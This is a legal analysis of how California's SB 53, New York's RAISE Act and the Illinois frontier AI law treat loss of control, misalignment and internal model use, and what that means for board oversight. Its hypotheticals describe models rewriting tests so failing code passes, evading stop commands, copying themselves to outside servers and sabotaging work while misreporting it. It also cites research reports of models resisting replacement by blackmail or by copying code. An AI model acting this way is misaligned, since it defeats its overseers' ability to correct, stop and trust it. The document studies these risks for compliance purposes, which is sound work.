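# Loss of control and internal use of AI models under frontier AI safety laws, and when misalignment becomes a compliance matter for boards

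## The laws, the risks and the legal question

Frontier AI safety laws place safety duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California passed the first comprehensive one in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lawyers usually call SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois act). The three laws share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes one "core regulatory template" to which each later state has made its own additions.

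All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One of the listed kinds is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Some of the duties also apply to models that a company uses only internally. A company's lawyers therefore now have to consider whether a model might act against its developer's wishes and what it does before customers have access to it, which used to be questions for the research staff.

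### Four terms

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model for a harmful purpose. For example, someone planning an attack might get a model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The model does what the user wants, and the problem is the user's intent.

Misalignment occurs when a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developer and user did not intend. It can happen even if no one means any harm. For example, an engineer asks a model to make a program pass its tests, and the model rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes.

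Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for a model can no longer direct, correct or stop it. For example, a model might copy itself to rented servers and keep running there after its developer shuts down the original.

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the company releases it. For example, a company might use an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor. Internal use is a setting in which misuse, misalignment and loss of control can all occur.

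Misalignment and loss of control are often discussed together, but either can occur alone. If the engineer above quickly notices the altered tests and restores them, the model was misaligned but stayed under control. A developer can also lose control of a model that behaves exactly as designed, for example when a thief steals its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and the developer can no longer stop it.

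The text of SB 53, in the unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains neither "misuse" nor "misalignment". One of the legislature's findings traces catastrophic risk to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives loss of control as an example. "Malfunction" is wider than misalignment, since it would include an ordinary software fault. The phrase "loss of control" also appears in the list of incidents that a developer must report, and the act defines it in neither place. Findings impose no duties, but a court may well use them to interpret an undefined phrase, particularly as SB 53 tells courts to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes. The parallel finding in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the final RAISE Act, would help a court less, because it mentions concern about catastrophic risks but does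 not mention their sources.

### Who the laws cover, and from when

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

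A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. California and New York count the computing power that the company "has used, or intends to use", so a company that plans a run of this size is covered from the first day of the run. The same words seem to exclude a firm that lightly adjusts somebody else's frontier model, because that firm has not itself used the computing power. Illinois dropped the reference to intention. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power at the threshold. The result is probably the same, since the word "initiates" would add little if a company had to finish the run first, but a developer in the early weeks of a run could argue that the law does not yet cover it.

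All three laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, these definitions allow a company to be a frontier developer while its half-trained model is not yet a frontier model, and most of the duties concern the developer's frontier models. A company in the middle of its first large training run might therefore have the legal status but very few duties. If a company already has older frontier models in service, the duties plainly apply to those, and the doubt concerns only the new one.

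The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory counts as large if its group's combined revenue is above the threshold. A developer that first passes the threshold in 2026 therefore becomes large in 2027. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a report when they release a model, notify the state of serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the duties on internal use apply almost entirely to large developers.

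New York's RAISE Act also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. California's SB 53 has no matching clause. California's thresholds may change, because its Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

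| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final text) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duties that start later | None of the main ones | None of the main ones | Safety framework and yearly audit, 1 January 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

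The California dates come from the law firm Alston & Bird, and those for Illinois from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. In December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force. The whole RAISE Act and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois postponed the framework (the published document on managing catastrophic risk) and the independent audit to 2028. It set no separate date for incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, so those duties begin with the rest of the act. For a year, Illinois will require large developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments without requiring the framework under which a company would normally make those assessments. This gap should matter little in practice, since SB 53 has required large developers to have a framework since January 2026.

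Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the rewrite as bringing the law closer to California's. The rewrite, S. 8828, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, so commentary from before March 2026 may describe provisions that no longer exist. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a legislative tracking page, records the signing as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The bill matches the codified law on the points that can be compared. The definitions in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), taken from the state's codified statutes, follow the bill word for word, and the codified article has the same ten sections under the same headings.

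SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it, but no federal statute or order had displaced any of the three laws by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the previous year's attempts to displace them came from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement.

### The main duties

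Unless a state is named, the duties below appear in all three laws.

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use.
- It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model (makes it available to outsiders), and a large one must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
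- A large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which is one of four listed kinds of event, within 15 days of discovering it in California and within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened in New York and Illinois.
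- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- In California developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and Illinois has whistleblower rules of its own.
- In New York a large frontier developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs.
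- In Illinois, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

New York's list could grow without another vote in the legislature. The RAISE Act lets the new office make rules, and the office may consider adding further reporting after an incident and direct filing of frameworks with the state.

### What the directors need to know

Whether a risk is a legal matter or only a commercial one makes a large difference to a company's directors. Delaware law governs the boards of most large American companies, wherever they do business. Its courts start from the business judgement rule, under which they do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Directors also have an oversight duty, often named after the 1996 Caremark case,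 to try in good faith to have a reporting system and respond to its warnings. Delaware courts have been far readier to hold directors to account under this duty for ignoring the company's legal obligations than for misjudging business risk, on the reasoning that a company may choose how much commercial risk to take but must obey the law. For example, a board might let an internal research model work with wide permissions and little monitoring to save time. If no law bears on that decision, a bad outcome is a commercial mistake. If the law requires the company to follow its own published rules on internal use, and the directors had been told that staff were ignoring those rules, the decision begins to look like tolerating a violation.

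The question is therefore which risks from misalignment and internal use create legal obligations for the company under the three statutes, and how far directors must oversee those obligations as compliance matters rather than weigh them as business matters. Answering it requires separating three issues that are easily confused: whether a risk falls within the statutory definition, whether the developer must describe or report it, and whether the developer must prevent it.

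The duties attached to "catastrophic risk" come from the provisions that use the term, not from its definition. If a large developer runs an unreleased model on its own systems, and its engineers see a real prospect of the model evading its monitoring and launching cyberattacks that could cost billions of dollars, that risk falls within the definition. The other provisions then require the company to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages such risks, and to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of them.

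None of this requires a company to prevent the harm. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and gives no official the power to order a model switched off. New York comes closest to a ban by prohibiting large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that rule applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company's own framework can, however, create a duty to prevent harm, limited to what the company has promised in it. If the company has promised to restrict any model that crosses a certain threshold, it is legally bound to do so, because the statute requires companies to follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

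The reporting duty has its own criteria, separate from the definition. A developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes bodily injury, even if only one person is hurt and the harm is far below fifty deaths. The engineer's rewritten tests would normally fall outside both the definition and the reporting duty.

These laws can be read as little more than disclosure statutes. California's legislature encouraged that reading when it declared its intent "to create more transparency" and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. On that reading, a board need only ensure that accurate documents go out on time. The duty to comply with the framework supports a more demanding reading, under which the company's own safety commitments are legally binding and neglecting them is a breach. Both readings leave room for a company that files everything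 correctly, keeps every promise in a thin framework, and goes on using a model that its own engineers think dangerous.

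## How the definition of catastrophic risk covers loss of control

Most duties in the three laws apply to "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term largely determines which cases of misalignment and loss of control a company must treat as a legal matter. California's definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (the Assembly's version of the 2026 rewrite), follows it clause by clause. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's client note, lists the same kinds of conduct and exclusions for Illinois, so California's wording can represent all three.

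To count as catastrophic, a risk must pass a conduct test and a harm test. Under the conduct test, the harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things. Under the harm test, that one incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", the developer's own activities must contribute materially to the harm, and no exclusion may apply.

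An incident must meet both tests, however extreme it is on one of them. If a model escapes from its developer and does $10 million of damage, the harm is too small. If a model misreads a pressure gauge at a chemical plant and 60 people die in the explosion, the harm is large enough, but the misreading is probably none of the three kinds of conduct.

### The conduct test

Clause (A) covers a model that provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It mainly addresses misuse, because assistance implies a recipient, and people who build such weapons usually intend to. The clause does not strictly require a bad motive, so it could also cover a model that gave weapon designs to someone who had not asked for them. It does not clearly cover a model that makes and releases a weapon by itself, because that model is assisting nobody.

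Clause (B) covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The cause can be misuse, as when a criminal tells a model to break into banks and leaves it running for a week. It can also be misalignment, as when a company asks a model to collect unpaid debts and the model, unprompted, threatens to publish the debtors' medical records. Both cases qualify if the harm is large enough.

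Oddly, clause (B) does not apply to a cyberattack in which a criminal approves every step, even if the attack costs billions, because the criminal is supervising the model. The comparison with human crime is also awkward, because murder, extortion and theft depend partly on the offender's intent, and the act does not explain how that requirement applies to a model. A nurse who gives a fatal dose through an arithmetic mistake has not committed murder, and presumably a model that makes the same mistake has not met the clause either. If the logs show that the model chose the dose in order to kill the patient, the comparison with murder is much stronger, provided that a court accepts the logs as evidence of purpose.

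Clause (C), the evasion clause, covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It requires no human wrongdoer and no crime, and it applies even when people are watching. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to balance its network. The operators order the model to stop making changes, but it continues through a connection they forgot to close. The network fails, and 60 people are seriously hurt in the blackout. Clause (C) is the only one that clearly fits, because nobody has misused the model, and balancing a network against orders is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

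The legislature's finding on "malicious uses and malfunctions" supports this division, since its three examples (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) each match one of the clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill dated 11 September 2025, gives the fullest official explanation. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, a category it attributes to a "misalignment between the model's functionality and its intended purpose". It also describes a requirement that developers explain whether their risks arise from "misuse or model evasion". The analysis is not law, but California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and this one is good evidence that legislators had the issue of misalignment before them when they voted.

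### The harm test

Suppose that a model evades its developer's control and destroys data worth $400 million. The data probably counts as property, since SB 53 defines property to include intangible property. The loss is well below the $1 billion threshold, but the definition concerns the risk as well as the result. If the model had access to data worth $3 billion and stopped at $400 million because a network link happened to fail, the smaller loss is evidence that the developer was running a catastrophic risk.

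If news of the escape took $1.2 billion off the developer's market value, none of that loss would count toward the harm test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lost value of equity is not damage to or loss of property for the purposes of SB 53, and New York has a separate section with the same rule. If the incident also ruined $300 million of servers, the total for the test would be $300 million. The exclusion concerns a fall in value, however. If the model had moved $1.2 billion of shares out of customers' accounts, the customers would have lost the shares themselves, which looks like an ordinary loss of property.

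Sixty serious injuries in one incident pass the test, but 60 spread across three incidents of 20 do not, because each incident must exceed 50 by itself. Deaths and serious injuries seem to add together, since the definition counts people who suffer either, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries in one incident would be enough. Casualties and damage do not add together, so an incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage falls short of both thresholds.

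The words "single incident" matter more for misalignment than for most kinds of misuse, because if a model has a harmful tendency, every copy probably has it, and the copies may be working for many customers at once. For example, copies of one model in thirty hospitals might each evade the staff's controls at some point over six months, with two patients seriously injured at each hospital, or 60 in total. The act gives no guidance on whether this is one incident or thirty, so the answer depends on how a court groups events. The case for one incident would be fairly strong if the copies exchanged messages and followed a common plan, but weak if they merely shared a flaw.

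The drafting history supports the narrower view. In July 2025 the bill still referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025) analysis records, and the thirty hospitals might well have counted as one course of conduct. The legislature later removed "scheme, or course of conduct". A lawyer could still argue from grammar that "arising from a single incident" qualifies only the property damage, which would let deaths and injuries accumulate across incidents. The committee's September analysis weighs against this reading, since it sets out both kinds of harm and then requires "such harm" to arise from a single incident. That reading would also leave deaths and injuries without any link to the three kinds of conduct, which makes little sense.

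### Likelihood and cause

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated it, so a developer cannot escape the definition by declining to test its models. "Material" presumably excludes remote or trivial risks, but the act sets no probability. A 1 per cent chance of a $2 billion loss has an expected cost of $20 million, which is a lot to most people but very little to a company with billions in revenue, and the act does not settle which comparison matters. Because the definition covers only enormous harms, a fairly small probability should be enough to make a risk material, though no court has yet said so.

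The September analysis has evidence for both sides of an argument about foreseeability. It describes tests in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for its successor, models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent, and an Anthropic model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. After these reports, a large developer would struggle to argue that evasion in general was unforeseeable. But the analysis also notes that these behaviours occurred in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the extent of the risk. A developer could use that disagreement to argue that the risk from one particular model was not material. The company's own test results for that model would probably matter more than either point.

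The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. A material contribution must be more than trifling, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. In the blackout example, a storm might already have weakened the lines, but the risk would still qualify if the model's changes caused a substantial part of the damage.

Two earlier bills had special rules for harm that occurred through another person's actions. The RAISE Act as the New York legislature first passed it in 2025 (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025) attributed such harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. Under an Illinois bill of the same year (Illinois General Assembly,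 *HB3506*), the test was whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The enacted definition has no such rule, so a human criminal's involvement does not automatically exclude a risk. The only test is whether the developer's contribution was material.

### The exclusions

Apart from the rule on equity, the definition leaves out three sources of risk.

The definition excludes risk from information a model provides if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is clearly aimed at the weapons clause, so the risk from a model reciting a chemistry textbook's passage on nerve agents does not count. It has almost no effect on loss of control, where the harm comes from what a model does rather than what a reader learns from it.

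The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully use a model in an attack that kills 60 people, the risk of those deaths is outside the definition. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the model evades the armed forces' control during a lawful operation. A risk that comes from the evasion should probably still count, because the evasion is hardly an activity of the government. There is no equivalent exclusion for state and foreign governments.

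Finally, the definition leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion matters because models usually act through agent software, a program that gives the model tools and passes its instructions to other systems. If a bug in the agent software disables its stop button and a scheduled task keeps deleting files without further instruction from the model, the fault lies in the software and the model's developer can rely on the exclusion. If the model keeps issuing deletion commands after the operator presses the button, it contributes to the harm and the exclusion does not apply.

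### How the wording changed

Early frontier AI bills did not include evasion of control among the harms they regulated. The main ancestor of SB 53 is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis* describes an early version that used the term "hazardous capability", which included causing at least $500 million of damage through autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human. A later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and ended its list with other grave harms of comparable severity. The blackout caused by a disobedient model could have qualified only under that last item. SB 1047 also had early versions of the exclusions for public information and for combined software.

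Loss of control came into SB 1047 mainly through incident reporting. Reportable events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. New York's first RAISE Act used the same phrase in its definition of a "safety incident", and similarly required the event to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The phrase was broad enough to cover the model in the earlier example that rewrote an engineer's tests, since nobody had asked it to. The dispute would have been about whether the episode was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 rewrite of the Act replaced this category with the narrower reporting definition that California uses.

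New York's first version mentioned evasion only as something to test for. Developers had to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether a model could be misused, or could "evade the control of its large developer or user", in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. Critical harm itself could come only from weapons or autonomous crime. The Illinois bill HB3506 went further and listed evasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and crime. LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025), a legislative tracking page, dates the bill's introduction to 7 February 2025. By July, SB 53 had an almost identical phrase, though the similarity does not establish who borrowed from whom.

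| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Autonomous crime | Any crime needing intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same range of crimes | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
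| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, including precise instructions for one | Only as an autonomous crime | Conducting or assisting one | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Not listed | Something to test for | A "dangerous capability" | One of three kinds of conduct |

Between July and September 2025, the California legislature narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents. According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers shortened the list of crimes, added the exclusions and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text defined a dangerous capability as a model's capacity to do things such as evade control, whereas the enacted text refers to a model actually doing them. A developer assessing future risk must therefore consider incidents in which the model evades control, not just incidents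 involving a model that could. The only change that broadened the definition lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

The changes are mixed for loss of control, because companies must report a narrower range of events but the central definition now covers a model that evades control even if no crime occurs. Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, the blackout would have been a critical harm only if the model's conduct also amounted to a crime. Under the enacted laws, the evasion is enough to meet the conduct test.

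### What counts as evading control

None of the three laws defines "evading" or "control". Courts often give an undefined technical term the meaning that specialists give it, but specialists offer little guidance here. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common and usable definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most writers define the loss without defining control itself.

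In the ordinary sense, to evade something is to get round it, which implies that the model does something. Loss of control can happen without that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, includes cases in which people passively give control away. For example, staff might check a model's decisions less and less until nobody remembers how to run the operation without it. They would then have lost control without the model evading anything. Similarly, when a model's weights are stolen, the thief, not the model, evades the developer's security. Harm that follows a theft could still meet the conduct test through the weapons clause or the unsupervised-crime clause.

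It is less clear whether evasion requires something like a purpose. A model might ignore an order to stop because it is pursuing a goal, or because a fault scrambled the order. The July draft listed malfunctions, misuse and evasion of control as three separate sources of risk for developers to test for, which suggests that its drafters did not regard evasion as a kind of malfunction. The finding in the enacted law suggests the opposite, since it names only malicious uses and malfunctions as sources of risk. The better reading is probably that a model evades control when its own behaviour defeats a control that people are trying to use, whatever explains the behaviour. Otherwise, applying the law would depend on proving what the model was trying to do, which researchers often cannot establish.

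"Control" has at least two plausible meanings, the power to stop a model and the power to direct it reliably. The difference matters most when a model quietly sabotages its work. Suppose that a model reviewing code for a payments network approves faulty changes while reporting that it checked them carefully. The network then fails and destroys records worth $1.5 billion. Engineers could have switched the model off at any time, but they did not know they needed to. The sabotage is not theft, and it is doubtful whether it is a cyberattack, because the model used only the access that its operators gave it. The model evaded control from its first false report if control means reliable direction, but it never did so if control means the power to stop it.

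Other definitions disagree on the same point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, reserves "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The sabotage does not meet this definition, since the engineers could regain control by pressing a button. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition because it limits the term to catastrophic or existential cases. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to compliance with the EU's AI Act, uses a much broader definition. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the code concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it names deception as a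 possible cause. People cannot reliably direct a model that lies to them about its work.

The table applies the definitions to five cases, ignoring the size of the harm. The answers are interpretations, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Case | Evasion clause in the three laws | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
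| A model ignores a stop command for an hour, until engineers cut the power | Probably | No | Probably |
| A model hides faults in its work, and engineers could stop it at any time | Unclear | No | Probably |
| A thief runs stolen weights and the model obeys the thief | Probably not | No | Unclear |
| Staff hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The evasion clause is thus wider than the international report's definition in that it covers brief or reversible losses of control, so an hour of disobedience that costs $2 billion is enough. It is narrower in that it leaves out the slow, voluntary surrender of control, which may be irreversible. The state laws measure severity in casualties and dollars, whereas the international report measures it by how hard control would be to recover. A model that escaped permanently and did nothing harmful would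 meet the report's definition, but it would be a catastrophic risk under the state laws only if serious harm were still foreseeable.

Other parts of SB 53 support both sides of the sabotage question. The part of the framework on internal use must cover risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which implies that escape from oversight can be a source of catastrophic risk, and that risk fits most naturally under the evasion clause. But the definition of a reportable incident mentions a developer's "controls or monitoring", which suggests that the two are different, and a model that fools its monitors has not necessarily escaped its controls.

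The wide reading seems stronger, particularly as the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. The main objection is that this reading would make every small act of disobedience count as evasion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. The harm test answers most of this objection, because a chatbot that swears at a customer does not put 50 lives or $1 billion at risk. A cautious company should still assume that concealed sabotage counts, although a company could reasonably argue in court that it does not.

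The words "or user" may widen the clause further, because a model need only evade the control of either its developer or its user. Suppose a hospital uses a model to manage its ventilators, and the model continues after the staff tell it to stop. Even if the developer could cut off the hospital's access in a minute, the model has evaded its user's control, so the risk of such an event meets the conduct test. Read literally, the words would also cover a model that refuses a dangerous order because its developer trained it to refuse. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, since the refusal is the developer's control working as intended, but the definition contains no express exception for it.

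Jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules, is a harder case. The user might then direct the model step by step through a cyberattack. The unsupervised-crime clause does not apply, because the user supervises the attack. The developer has arguably lost control of the model, which now does what those rules forbid. If that counts as evasion, the evasion clause covers a large class of misuse that the legislature seems to have excluded when it limited the cyberattack provision to attacks without human oversight. The more natural reading is that the user evaded the developer's control and the model obeyed the user.

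For models with openly released weights, the evasion clause applies mainly through the words "or user." Once anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no practical way to stop the copies, so it is hard to say that a copy has evaded the developer's control. The person running the copy can still try to direct and stop it. If the copy defeats those attempts, and the developer's decision to release the weights materially contributed to the harm, the clause can apply to the developer.

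## How the laws reach models used inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer has access to it. Engineers might connect it to the company's code and servers in its first week, while managers are still deciding whether to sell it. In Transformer's July 2026 news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the danger to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

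All three laws cover this period, but only some of their duties apply during it. Which ones apply depends mostly on the difference between "use" and "deploy".

### Use and deployment

Catastrophic risk, as defined, can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Those words cover a model from the start of training until the company deletes it. "Deploy" is much narrower. It means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it excludes access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore have 5,000 employees relying on a model all day without having deployed it, though lending a preview to one bank for the bank's own work counts as deployment.

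The laws do not define internal use. Their definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" alongside "deployment", so "use" must cover something that deployment does not, most obviously the developer's own use.

*California's SB 53*, an explanation of the act by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as focused on "deployment-stage obligations". It contrasts SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before a developer began training. The description fits the transparency report, which a developer must publish only when it deploys a model. It fits the other duties less well, as shown in the table, which lists what SB 53 requires of a large frontier developer for one new model, with each stage taken separately.

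| Duty | Training begun | Limited internal use | Extensive internal use | Outside evaluation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce catastrophic risk as the framework provides | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review assessments and safeguards (framework item 4) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manage risk from internal use (framework item 10) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for the staff's own use |
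| Send the state a summary of internal-use assessments | Doubtful | If the company has made one | If the company has made one | Unclear | If the company has made one |
| Report critical safety incidents | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first column is doubtful because a partly trained model may not yet be a "frontier model". It should become one once the training run has used more than 10^26 operations, even if training continues.

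New York and Illinois follow the same pattern once their duties take effect, and both add one duty that clearly applies from the start of training. By then, a large developer must have filed its disclosure statement. Illinois requires developers to renew the statement every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. From the statement, the state learns who is training a model but not how dangerous the model is.

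New York's act covers only models with some connection to the state. This limit matters more before release than after it, because almost any commercial model will have users in New York. A company could train a model in Texas and let only its California staff use it, and the act would probably not apply to that model until an employee in New York used it.

### Who counts as a third party

The line between internal use and deployment depends on who is a "third party", another term that the laws leave undefined. For example, if a laboratory gives an unreleased model to its parent company's advertising division and the division is a third party, the laboratory has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. Otherwise, the division's work is internal use and the laboratory doesn't have to tell the public. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, which suggests that the drafters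 saw them as one enterprise, but the act applies that rule only to its revenue threshold.

Contractors raise a similar problem. The exclusion from "deploy" covers access for developing or evaluating "the frontier model", which seems to mean the model the third party receives. It covers an outside programmer who uses a model to help improve that same model, but it does not clearly apply if the programmer uses the model to write training code for its successor. In that case, the developer may have deployed an unreleased model without realizing it. The developer's best argument is that a contractor working under its direction is part of the company for this purpose.

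Early-access programmes are harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives a preview to 50 companies and asks them to report faults. The companies want the model for their own work, but the exclusion refers to the developer's purpose in making it available, so the developer could call the whole programme evaluation. That claim would be plausible for a closely observed two-week trial, but much less so if the companies paid for a year's access. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sensibly advises general counsel to identify every use that might count as deployment.

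### Item 4: review before extensive use

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. The fourth is how the company reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Extensive internal use thus calls for the same kind of review as a public release.

The word "extensively" is hard to apply because it could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing, the length of time or the range of tasks. These measures can rank the same uses differently. In one company, 4,000 employees might use a model to tidy their emails, with no access to any other system. In another, three researchers might run 10,000 copies of a model that can change the company's training code. The researchers' model is far more dangerous, but a company that measured extent by number of users could leave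 it out of the review.

Some companies use their models extensively for internal work. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI reported that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows how much of the work unreleased models did or how carefully people checked it. Those details matter for judging the danger, but they don't affect whether Item 4 applies, because it covers both released and unreleased models.

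Item 4 also depends on somebody making a decision, but internal use often spreads without one. Ten engineers might try a model in January, 200 might be using it by March, and by June it might be writing most of the company's code. The company could argue that it never decided on extensive use and so was never required to do a review. A court would probably find that managers who watch use grow and allow it to continue have made a decision. The court would still have to choose a date for that decision, and by then the review could no longer come before the use.

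A careful company can avoid the problem by writing its own trigger for a review into the framework, such as a model passing 100 internal users or any copy gaining permission to alter training code. The company would then be bound to follow that trigger. However, companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework contains fewer commitments they could breach.

New York requires more detail than California. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A framework stating only "We review our safeguards before any extensive internal use" might satisfy California, but it would be hard to call detailed. A company that publishes one framework for both states will therefore need to write it to New York's standard. Morrison Foerster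 lists review before extensive internal use among the subjects of the Illinois framework.

### Item 10: risk from internal use

Item 10 requires the framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York's law has the same requirement, and Morrison Foerster includes internal-use risk in its list for Illinois.

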